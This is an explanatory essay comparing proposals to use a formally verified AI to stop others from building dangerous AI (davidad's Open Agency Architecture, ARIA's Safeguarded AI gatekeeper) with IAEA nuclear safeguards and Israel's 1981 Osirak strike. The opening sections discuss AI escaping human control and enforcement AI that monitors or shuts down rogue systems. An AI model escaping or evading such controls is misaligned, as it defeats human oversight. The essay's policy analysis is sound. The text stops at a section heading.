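# IAEA safeguards and strikes on nuclear programmes as precedents for enforcing limits on AI

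## The AI proposal and why nuclear history is compared with it

Some AI safety researchers expect AI systems to become capable of causing a global catastrophe, either through human misuse or by escaping human control. They use the term "acute risk period" for the time when some actor could cause such a catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. A developer cannot end this period just by making its own systems safe, because a less careful developer can still build a dangerous one. Ending it requires either stopping other developers too or making the world robust enough that they cannot do catastrophic damage. In its 2024 strategy update, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought it had become more plausible that humanity would take on a very large project to end the acute risk period.

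Verified-AI stabilization is the proposed use of a formally verified AI system to prevent others from building or running catastrophically dangerous AI. An AI system is formally verified if there is a mathematical proof that its behaviour satisfies a written specification, relative to a stated model of the world. The proof covers every case that the model allows, while testing covers only the cases someone tried.

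### The Open Agency Architecture

The main example is a design by the software engineer David Dalrymple, who writes under the name davidad. He published it as an early draft in December 2022, under the title *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In an earlier essay, *AI Neorealism*, he had asked how best to build an AI system that helps to end the acute risk period ethically, without creating catastrophic risks of its own that would be worse than the status quo. He wanted a stopgap that would hold off disaster while people worked on the harder problem of building an AI that shares all human values.

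The essay also sets a test for any such strategy. Each member of a coalition strong enough to carry it out, roughly a weighted majority of the decision-makers who matter for AI, should, if well informed, prefer it to the alternatives by their own standards. The test leaves out the parties outside the coalition, who would be the targets of any enforcement.

Work on the architecture would begin with a world model, a formal description of the parts of reality relevant to catastrophe. AI systems would draft it from scientific data, and human experts would check each change, as programmers review one another's code. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), a walk-through that Dalrymple proofread, describes a model with many scales, from quantum chemistry upwards. The model uses the fine scales only where they matter. For example, it needs the laws of chemistry to rule out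 an explosion when a robot is running a chemistry experiment, but can mostly do without them in a room where there is no experiment.

Nobody knows the right probability for everything in such a model, and Dalrymple does not ask the modellers to pretend otherwise. In place of one probability distribution the model has a whole set of them, 𝒞, and a plan must be safe under the worst one. If H is some harm and ε the highest risk that people will accept, the requirement is

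max P(H) ≤ ε, taken over every distribution P in 𝒞.

This protects against mistakes in the science only if something in the set comes close to the truth. Dalrymple bets that people can build and understand a model this good, which he calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. According to Kolly and Segerie, he expected the modelling to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter on their post found this very implausible and doubted that anyone could prove even a robot factory safe this way.

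The specification comes from stakeholders. Dalrymple wants a list of measurable features of possible futures, chosen so that keeping all of them near zero makes human survival highly probable. Most would be prohibitions, such as not raising anyone's risk of death, because prohibitions require much less agreement about what a good life is. Kolly and Segerie relay his analogy that a person who understands nothing about music can still be confident that hearing is safe below 80 decibels. AI systems called elicitors would help people put their demands into the formal language of the world model. Some would also look for gaps in the list by searching for futures that meet every stated demand but that people would hate.

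Because the demands will conflict, a "bargaining solver" would calculate what each candidate plan is worth to each stakeholder and pick one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse. The stakeholders would then decide, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it. Kolly and Segerie list countries, religions, companies and future generations as possible stakeholders, and consider choosing and weighting them among the plan's main difficulties.

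The proof comes between the bargaining over demands and the final vote. A reinforcement-learning system, which improves by trial and error, trains inside the world model until it has a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A model checker, a program that compares a system's possible behaviours with a formal property, then tries to prove that the policy stays within the specification. Other AI systems may suggest where the checker should look. Bad suggestions waste computing time but cannot get a false proof accepted, because a separate verified program checks the result. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022.

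The proof applies to the model, so it doesn't cover a way of causing harm that the model omits, or a harm that the specification omits. Dalrymple had once objected to a similar programme by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the grounds that the map is not the territory, but by 2022 he thought it plausible that people could make good enough maps.

Deployment has a time limit, and the training reward would turn negative for any system that ran past its deadline. A top-level policy would make high-level plans and assign narrow tasks to short-lived AI systems. Dalrymple suggested "some number of decades" for the top-level policy. Kolly and Segerie, writing a few months later, gave the example of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow systems. For people living under the arrangement, Dalrymple's limit would make it closer to a regime than a trial.

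The least detailed part of the plan is how the system would stop other people's AI. Dalrymple referred to an "anti-AGI defensive" AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or more. Dalrymple also mentioned, in a footnote, an initial period in which the system would build "planetary-scale infrastructure". The stakeholders would choose the method. Kolly and Segerie give two examples of methods, nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot.

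### From the architecture to Safeguarded AI

In March 2024 Dalrymple marked the 2022 post as largely outdated and referred readers to the thesis of Safeguarded AI, the programme he was then directing at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) narrowed the near-term goal to a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the consequences of another AI agent's actions and keeps that agent within agreed limits, in one application at a time. One suggested demonstration was balancing an electricity grid.

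Dalrymple's larger aim was still to create a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative safety guarantees could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI, that this was possible in under 15 years, and that it would yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. Rival developers would then have a reason to agree to this approach.

He backed this up with a simple game. Two players each choose between AI with guarantees and mainstream AI without them. A player who accepts the restriction earns only a fraction α₀ of the unconstrained returns for T years, until the acute risk period is over, and full returns after that. With a yearly discount factor γ, the share of the total value that this player keeps is

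α = γ^T + α₀(1 − γ^T).

With a discount rate of 5.33 per cent, ten years of restriction and α₀ at 16.9 per cent, the player keeps about 66 per cent. Dalrymple put the prevailing perception in 2024 at 30 years and 3 per cent, where the players do not want to cooperate. He hoped that a successful programme would move it to 13 years and 6 per cent, where the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other does too.

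He assumed, rather than derived, that safe designs are "multilateralist", meaning that whoever loses the race to a safe design still gets at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets. A rival government that distrusted the winner would expect a much smaller share, and its payoffs might then define a different game.

The programme has since changed a great deal. In November 2025 ARIA dropped its machine-learning track, which was to have adapted frontier models to the gatekeeper's work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the abilities the track was meant to develop to arrive without it. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the track to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It then cancelled the next round of projects in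 physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA explained the change on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, saying that rapid progress had falsified its earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Open availability would let people get the same capabilities without going through the gatekeeper, which would then do little good.

Nora Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became technical adviser, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and she directs the £59 million programme, due to finish at the end of 2027, towards making society more resilient. Its main planned product is an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write software and prove it correct. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the American defence research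 agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have taken too much labour to use on large systems, but Ammann expects AI to change this.

In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. A firewall protects whoever installs it and doesn't stop anyone from building anything, so installing one requires no one else's consent. The system that the 2022 post envisaged for stabilizing the world remains a proposal, and ARIA has stopped counting on the international consensus that was supposed to lead to it.

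### The nuclear comparison

Writers on the subject distinguish two ways of bringing about a change this large. A pivotal act is a single large action, by one person, institution or AI system, that moves the world off a dangerous path. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), gives the example of one institution imposing a worldwide network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters that would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. A pivotal process is a change of the same size made by many institutions, each doing part of it. Setting up Critch's emitters would be a pivotal process if various states and companies separately designed them and installed them in their own jurisdictions.

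Dalrymple's architecture is hard to classify as a pivotal act or a pivotal process, because many stakeholders would write the specification but one system would then carry out the plan. Kolly and Segerie describe its task as a pivotal process, yet one of them, reviewing the post later, called the plan a way to perform "a true pivotal act". Critch thinks pivotal processes are safer than pivotal acts, but others dispute this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied by asking Critch what violence he had in mind for countries that refused to let their computers be monitored.

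Governments have had to answer a question like Yudkowsky's about nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment, now usually done in fast-spinning centrifuges, raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons designers generally want about 90 per cent, and the same kind of centrifuge can produce both. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the more common isotope, absorbs neutrons. Before a state can use it in a bomb, it must separate the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing. A civilian nuclear industry can therefore bring a state much of the way to a weapon, so other states have reason to want to know what happens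 inside it.

States have tried to detect and stop nuclear weapons programmes in two very different ways. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and have accepted safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The other way is unilateral counterproliferation, or stopping another state's weapons programme by force or sabotage, without its consent or international authorization. The standard example is Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981.

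Nuclear comparisons are common in writing about AI, but they concern different things. When ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, it promised safety guarantees of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. That is a comparison with reactor engineering, where an operator shows that its own plant will not melt down. Verified-AI stabilization also involves an enforcer that monitors, limits or stops the activity of states and firms (the constrained parties). A proof that the enforcer's AI meets its specification would not show whether anyone had asked the constrained parties for their agreement.

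Dalrymple's writings support both readings. In the 2024 thesis, he hoped that the programme's software would grow into a global mechanism through which developers check certificates from one another's AI systems against internationally agreed norms, which resembles safeguards. The defensive AI he described in 2022 would build infrastructure across the planet on the authority of a weighted majority, so it could affect states that had not consented. This raises the questions of whether a verified-AI scheme would resemble inspection by consent or the strike on Osirak, and how the states and firms it constrained would see it.

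## Safeguards by consent and how the IAEA applies them

States accept inspection under the NPT by joining the treaty, which they are free not to do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. A member's obligations depend on whether it is a nuclear-weapon state, which the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet that definition. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and nothing it does later can change that status under the treaty.

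### What a state promises and what it gets

Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to make nuclear weapons, acquire them or seek help in making them. Under Article III, it accepts IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so that the IAEA can verify the promise. The same article forbids members to send such a state nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, unless safeguards will cover the material. A government that wants to import a reactor therefore has a practical reason to let inspectors in.

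In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members commit to exchanging equipment and knowledge. The treaty puts no limit on enrichment or reprocessing. A member may legally build a plant that could make bomb material, as long as it puts the plant's material under safeguards and uses it peacefully. Article VI requires every member, including the five with weapons, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline.

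A state may also withdraw under Article X if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

Safeguards predate the NPT. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces them to exporters who sent their own inspectors to check how customers were using what they had bought. The IAEA first applied safeguards in 1959, to a Japanese research reactor running on Canadian uranium. Safeguards then covered only particular items, such as one reactor and its fuel, and did not apply to anything a state had built itself. The NPT extended them to all of a country's peaceful nuclear activity.

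### How much material, and how soon

The template for these country-wide agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Its stated objective is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and the deterrence of diversion by the risk of early detection. The IAEA put numbers on "timely" and "significant" only later.

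A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a bomb could be made, with an allowance for losses in processing. The IAEA's figure for plutonium is 8 kg, compared with about 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb. Detection is timely if it comes before the state could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. That takes weeks for separated plutonium but much longer for reactor fuel, which the state would first have to enrich or reprocess.

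| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | within one month |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | within one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | within three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | within one year |

Iran's stockpile shows how the count works. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, gives the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. If all of it was at 60 per cent, the uranium-235 in it came to

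440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg, and 265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6,

or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This isn't the same as ten bombs. Iran would still have had to enrich the material to about 90 per cent for a typical weapon, although a state that has reached 60 per cent has already done nearly all of the enrichment work. At 60 per cent, one significant quantity weighs about 42 kg in total. A diversion of less than a tenth of the stock would have been enough for a weapon, so inspectors need to account for nearly all of it.

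### The steps of a safeguards agreement

The state must first declare its nuclear material by sending the IAEA a report of everything covered by the agreement, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Uranium ore doesn't count. Full safeguards start when the uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The state also gives the IAEA design information for each facility, including the layout and the route material takes through it, and inspectors may visit to compare the building with the description.

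Accounting comes next, and INFCIRC/153 treats it as the most important measure. The IAEA divides facilities into "material balance areas", zones in which it is possible to measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator records each change, and the state reports the changes monthly. At intervals the operator also takes a physical inventory, measuring what is actually there. The difference between the books and the inventory is the "material unaccounted for":

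material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory.

The result is rarely zero, even when nobody has diverted any material, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA must judge whether the gap is larger than these causes can explain. This gets harder as plants get bigger. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent. The accounts alone could then fail to reveal a loss of 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities.

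Seals and cameras make up for part of this weakness. They can't prevent a theft, but they make it hard to hide one. Once inspectors have verified the contents of a store, they can close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure everything again. Cameras record activity in places from which material could leave, such as the pools that hold spent reactor fuel.

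Inspectors then check the state's reports against the operator's records and the records against the material, partly by taking their own measurements and samples. These routine inspections have limits that the state knows in advance. Inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in a facility. They must normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most others, though the IAEA may make some visits unannounced. Inspection time is also capped each year, and the cap for each reactor is equivalent to 50 days of one inspector's work. The state may reject individual inspectors and have its officials accompany the rest. The inspectors may not operate any equipment, and the IAEA must protect the commercial secrets they learn.

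One provision lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that does not involve explosives, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor. The state must tell the IAEA how much material is involved and promise not to make weapons from it, but inspectors cannot check the material while the navy has it. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the IAEA's Board of Governors in June 2026, noted that the IAEA was still consulting on the necessary arrangements with states that plan naval propulsion programmes.

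If routine inspections and the state's explanations don't give the IAEA enough information, it may ask for a special inspection, which can include places the state never declared. Even then, INFCIRC/153 provides for access "in agreement with the State". If the two sides disagree, they can go to arbitration, and in urgent cases the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can call on the state to act without delay.

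The Board also makes the formal finding against a state. Under INFCIRC/153, it can do so without establishing that the state diverted anything, as long as the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material under safeguards. A state therefore can't avoid a finding just by keeping inspectors away from the evidence. Before making a finding, the Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance.

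The IAEA's founding statute sets out the consequences of non-compliance. As Carlson and colleagues describe it, the Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The IAEA can stop its own assistance and ask for supplied materials back. It monitors states and its Board judges whether they comply, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize military force. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a permanent seat on the Council and can veto its decisions.

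### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

A large gap in this system became obvious in Iraq. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and during the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were running a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors had no practical way to look into those buildings, because their job was to verify what Iraq had declared. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council required it to open any site to inspection, and inspectors uncovered the programme within months. They later learned that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also planned to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel between two inspections.

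Safeguards had missed a weapons programme even though they worked as the agreements described. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives it more information and wider access. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, governments finalized the protocol's text in 1997, after the illicit programmes in Iraq and North Korea had exposed gaps in the safeguards.

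With a protocol in force, a state must declare much more than its nuclear material. The declaration includes uranium mines, research on enrichment and reprocessing even if it uses no nuclear material, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit any of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already working on the site. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. A cotton cloth wiped along a wall can pick up particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone.

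For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can conclude that declared material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA may in time draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, which means that inspectors have found no sign of hidden material or activities. The European Union reported that the IAEA had drawn this conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63. Nearly half of the states with an Additional Protocol had therefore not yet received the broader conclusion.

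The IAEA has also changed its planning, and now works out the routes by which each state could obtain material for a bomb and estimates how long each would take. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), short routes and those involving the most sensitive material get the most inspection. By mid-2025 the IAEA had used a standardized version of this method for 45 states with the broader conclusion. It reported that this had little effect on the total number of inspections, which also had to stay within existing resources.

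By the IAEA's count, 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol in force, which left 47 without one. Three non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT still lacked the comprehensive agreement the treaty requires, and two of them, Guinea and Somalia, brought agreements and protocols into force in 2026. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to a video at its November 2026 safeguards symposium, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

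### Saudi Arabia's refusal

A state that declines the Additional Protocol breaks no rule. Saudi Arabia is the most important current example, because it wants to enrich uranium. It once had so little nuclear material that it qualified for a "small quantities protocol", which in its original form suspends both the initial report and inspections. Saudi Arabia gave up that exemption in 2024, according to the IAEA, and so accepted ordinary safeguards, but it has not adopted the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against proliferation, finds this especially troubling because Saudi officials have openly threatened to match any Iranian nuclear weapon.

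American governments have usually expected countries that want nuclear cooperation to adopt the Additional Protocol. The agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 replaces the protocol with bilateral safeguards. These would cover only installations under the agreement, not any others that Saudi Arabia might build, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). At the start of December, the institute expected the agreement to come into force later that month.

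The deal has other controls. In *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, Nephew (2026) notes that Saudi enrichment would depend on a joint study, which must consider the risk of proliferation. Saudi Arabia also agreed not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent without American consent. Nephew considers this limit reasonably far from weapons-usable uranium, provided that somebody verifies compliance. However, 5 per cent is closer to weapons grade than it looks, because reaching it takes roughly three-quarters of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent.

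The IAEA is negotiating extra powers with Saudi Arabia. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, called the Additional Protocol the "ideal setup" but said that Saudi Arabia was preparing to accept something very similar for enrichment, reprocessing and conversion, the step that turns uranium into a form ready for enrichment. Murphy (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* that Grossi did not elaborate. The missing detail matters because the problem in Iraq was undeclared buildings, and extra access to declared enrichment plants would not solve it.

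A state can also stop applying the protocol after accepting it. Iran applied it from 2016 to 2021 under an agreement with the major powers, and stopped after the United States left that agreement.

### North Korea's declaration and departure

Inspectors caught North Korea in a false declaration. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the reprocessing plant, and chemical analysis of them contradicted the declaration.

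The method depends on radioactive decay. Plutonium from a reactor includes the isotope plutonium-241, about 5 per cent of which turns into americium-241 every year. Reprocessing removes the accumulated americium, so the ratio of americium to plutonium in a sample shows how long ago the reprocessing took place. The North Korean samples had several different ages, so the country must have reprocessed fuel several times and could have had more plutonium than it had declared, though the analysis could not show how much more.

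In February 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold waste from the undeclared work. North Korea refused. In March it announced it was leaving the NPT, and in April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect.

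Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It said one more day's notice was enough, because it had already served the rest in 1993. The other members have never formally settled whether this was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

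Detection worked in this case, more than 13 years before the test, but the response failed because the IAEA could only report and the Council chose not to coerce. The rules on withdrawal made matters worse. A safeguards agreement under INFCIRC/153 lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so a state that leaves the treaty also ends its inspections. It keeps the plants and skills it acquired as a member.

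### How well safeguards have worked

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Five of these are recognised as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and three never joined it, so North Korea is the only country to have built a weapon after joining. Some governments abandoned their weapons programmes. South Africa, which had built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991. The IAEA then examined its records and sites to check that it had declared all its nuclear material.

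It is hard to tell how much of this the inspectors achieved. Many states never wanted a bomb, others had American protection, and some accepted safeguards under pressure. Deterrence is also hard to observe, because governments rarely announce that they decided not to cheat for fear of being caught. Failures are easier to identify. The clearest is Iraq, where a programme that had run for years near the inspectors' usual route was discovered only after the country lost a war. Inspections also depend on continued access. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that for almost a year it had been unable to visit any of the Iranian facilities attacked in June 2025.

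The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada first proposed safeguards, including inspections, in November 1945. According to Carlson and colleagues, the leaders also warned that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from producing atomic weapons.

### The fairness objection

Many governments object that the treaty is unfair because it lets five states keep their weapons while everyone else submits to inspection. India, which refused to join, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Article III does not require the five to accept safeguards, so any they accept are voluntary. The 1967 cutoff only reflects who had tested a bomb by the time of the negotiations. Each of the five can also veto any amendment under Article VIII.

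The non-nuclear states were supposed to get disarmament in exchange, and supporters of the treaty can point to a fall in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. But all five nuclear-weapon states still have arsenals more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament, and the non-nuclear states have lost some of their leverage. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which gave up the chance to make later renewals conditional on disarmament.

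Defenders of the treaty reply that non-nuclear states accept inspection because they gain security from one another's restraint, not as a favour to the five. Most countries have more to fear from a neighbour's bomb than from the distant arsenals of the great powers, and each can go without a bomb if it is confident that its neighbours are doing the same. This is the logic of the stag hunt, the game that Dalrymple hoped would describe rival AI developers, and inspections provide evidence that the other players are cooperating. The IAEA's member states take this view in their resolution *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of Agency safeguards* (2024), crediting safeguards with increasing confidence among states and strengthening their collective security.

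Argentina and Brazil, for example, found inspections worthwhile even though the five nuclear-weapon states had not disarmed. In the 1980s both had nuclear plants outside full international inspection, and each had reason to worry about the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities, and they accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Both later joined the NPT.

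The reply explains why a state might sensibly accept an unequal treaty, but it doesn't make the inequality fair. It is also weaker for a state whose main rival is outside the treaty. Egypt is a member but its neighbour Israel, the region's only nuclear-armed state, is not, so Egypt gets no matching promise from Israel in return for its restraint. Egypt has refused to accept the Additional Protocol while Israel remains outside the NPT. Brazil has also refused it, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further commitments under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament.

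## Unilateral strikes and the self-defence argument for Osirak

On 7 June 1981, the Israeli air force destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA had found no breach. Israel had not joined the treaty and did not trust IAEA inspections to stop a hostile neighbour from building a bomb. It told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence, but no other state supported the raid.

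### What counts as unilateral counterproliferation

Several states can carry out unilateral counterproliferation together. What makes it unilateral is that neither the target nor any international body has authorized it.

A unilateral strike differs from export controls, in which a supplier refuses to sell its own goods. The Soviet Union, for example, sold Iraq a reactor but declined to provide weapons-grade uranium. Iraq may have resented the refusal, but it involved no attack on Iraqi territory.

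It also differs from war authorized by the Security Council, because states accept the Council's power to authorize force when they join the UN. Governments sometimes disagree about whether the Council has authorized a particular war. The United States claimed that earlier Council resolutions permitted its 2003 invasion of Iraq, but the legal scholar Ruys (2018) finds this unconvincing in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*.

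A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack thought to be imminent, such as one by bombers preparing to take off. A preventive strike is meant to remove a possible future threat. Bombing an unfinished reactor is preventive because the weapon doesn't yet exist. Chachko (2018) warns in *The Al-Kibar Strike* that writers often use the two words interchangeably. The difference matters because many lawyers accept some pre-emptive strikes, but few accept preventive ones.

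### An inspected reactor

In 1974 Iraq asked France for a 500-megawatt reactor of a 1950s type designed mainly to make plutonium for weapons. France refused but agreed to supply a research reactor modelled on its own Osiris. Israel put the reactor's power at 70 megawatts, while the IAEA put it at 40. The reactor's fuel was uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which is weapons grade. Italy sold Iraq "hot cells", shielded laboratories for handling radioactive material, in which Iraq might also have separated plutonium.

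Iraq had signed its safeguards agreement in 1972. Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, described the inspections at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981). Iraq could have diverted material in two ways. It could have removed fuel and extracted the uranium, so inspectors counted the fuel elements and checked for dummies. Or it could have surrounded the reactor core with a layer of natural or depleted uranium and made up to about 8 kg of plutonium a year, one significant quantity. Eklund said that anyone inspecting the reactor would see this layer. At the last inspection, in January 1981, inspectors found nothing missing.

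Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, replied with a list of weaknesses in the safeguards, most of them from a memorandum by three French scientists. Some were limits common to all routine inspections, such as advance notice and the restriction to declared sites. Inspectors visited Osirak only three or four times a year. In November 1980, early in its war with Iran, Iraq had told the IAEA that inspectors could not reach Baghdad for the time being. The discovery of Iraq's secret enrichment programme ten years later showed that Blum was right about undeclared sites, but it doesn't prove that Iraq could have misused Osirak itself undetected.

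The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as one significant quantity, which gives some idea of the danger from the fuel. France had promised Iraq about 80 kg of uranium and delivered 12 kg in June 1980. Israel expected France to deliver another 24 kg soon.

| Osirak fuel in Iraq | Uranium-235 at 93 per cent | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 12 kg (delivered by June 1981) | about 11 kg | 0.4 |
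| 36 kg (after the expected shipments) | about 33 kg | 1.3 |
| 80 kg (the full contract) | about 74 kg | 3.0 |

When Israel struck, Iraq had less than half a significant quantity in this fuel, though it also had some enriched uranium for its Soviet reactor. Completing the contract would have changed that. Iraq had turned down Caramel, a low-enriched alternative that the French Osiris reactor had used since 1979. Blum treated this refusal as evidence of bad intentions, but the French scientists he relied on also wrote that Iraq could make plutonium in the reactor with either fuel.

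### From diplomacy to the strike

*Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005), a study for the US Air Force, lists more than six years of Israeli efforts to stop the project by other means. Israel's foreign minister raised it in Paris in April 1975, before France and Iraq had completed their agreement. Israel later appealed to Italy, West Germany and the United States. It also approached Iran, where an official shared its concern but feared that a public campaign would draw attention to Iran's own nuclear plans. France kept replying that it would honour its contract and that its controls were adequate.

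In April 1979 saboteurs set off an explosion that wrecked the reactor's core at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, before it could be shipped. An unknown group of "ecologists" claimed responsibility, but European authorities suspected Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. In June 1980 somebody murdered Yehia al-Meshad, an Egyptian scientist working for Iraq, in his Paris hotel room. The press blamed Mossad for the murder too, though the French authorities were not convinced.

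In September 1980, days after the Iran–Iraq War began, two planes with Iranian markings attacked the Tuwaitha research centre, where Osirak stood, but failed to destroy the reactor. Ford attributes the attack to Iran. Iraq's foreign minister blamed Israel at the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981), and Blum denied it.

The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, asked his cabinet in October 1980 to approve an attack in principle. Ford thinks the attack took place the following June largely because of domestic politics. Begin was behind his rival Shimon Peres in the polls that May, and he believed Peres would not order a strike. Israel voted three weeks after the raid, and Begin stayed in office. But the reactor was close to completion, which gave Israel a military reason to act then, so we can't tell from the evidence which reason mattered more.

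Eight F-16s and six F-15s flew more than 1,000 km from Israel to the Osirak reactor and attacked for about two minutes. They arrived on a Sunday evening, when Israel expected the foreign staff to have gone home. Ruys reports that the raid killed four people, including a French technician. The reactor did not yet contain its fuel.

Israel reported the attack to the Security Council the next day, in a letter that Chachko quotes. The letter ended with a general rule: "Under no circumstances will we allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction". This became known as the Begin doctrine. Begin added that if Iraq rebuilt the reactor, Israel would do all it could to destroy it again. According to Ford, Begin had given his cabinet similar guidance in 1977, so the raid made an existing policy public. The doctrine does not require an enemy attack to be imminent, and it gives inspectors no role.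 Israel later struck reactors and other nuclear sites in Syria and Iran, including in 2025 and 2026.

### The law on striking first

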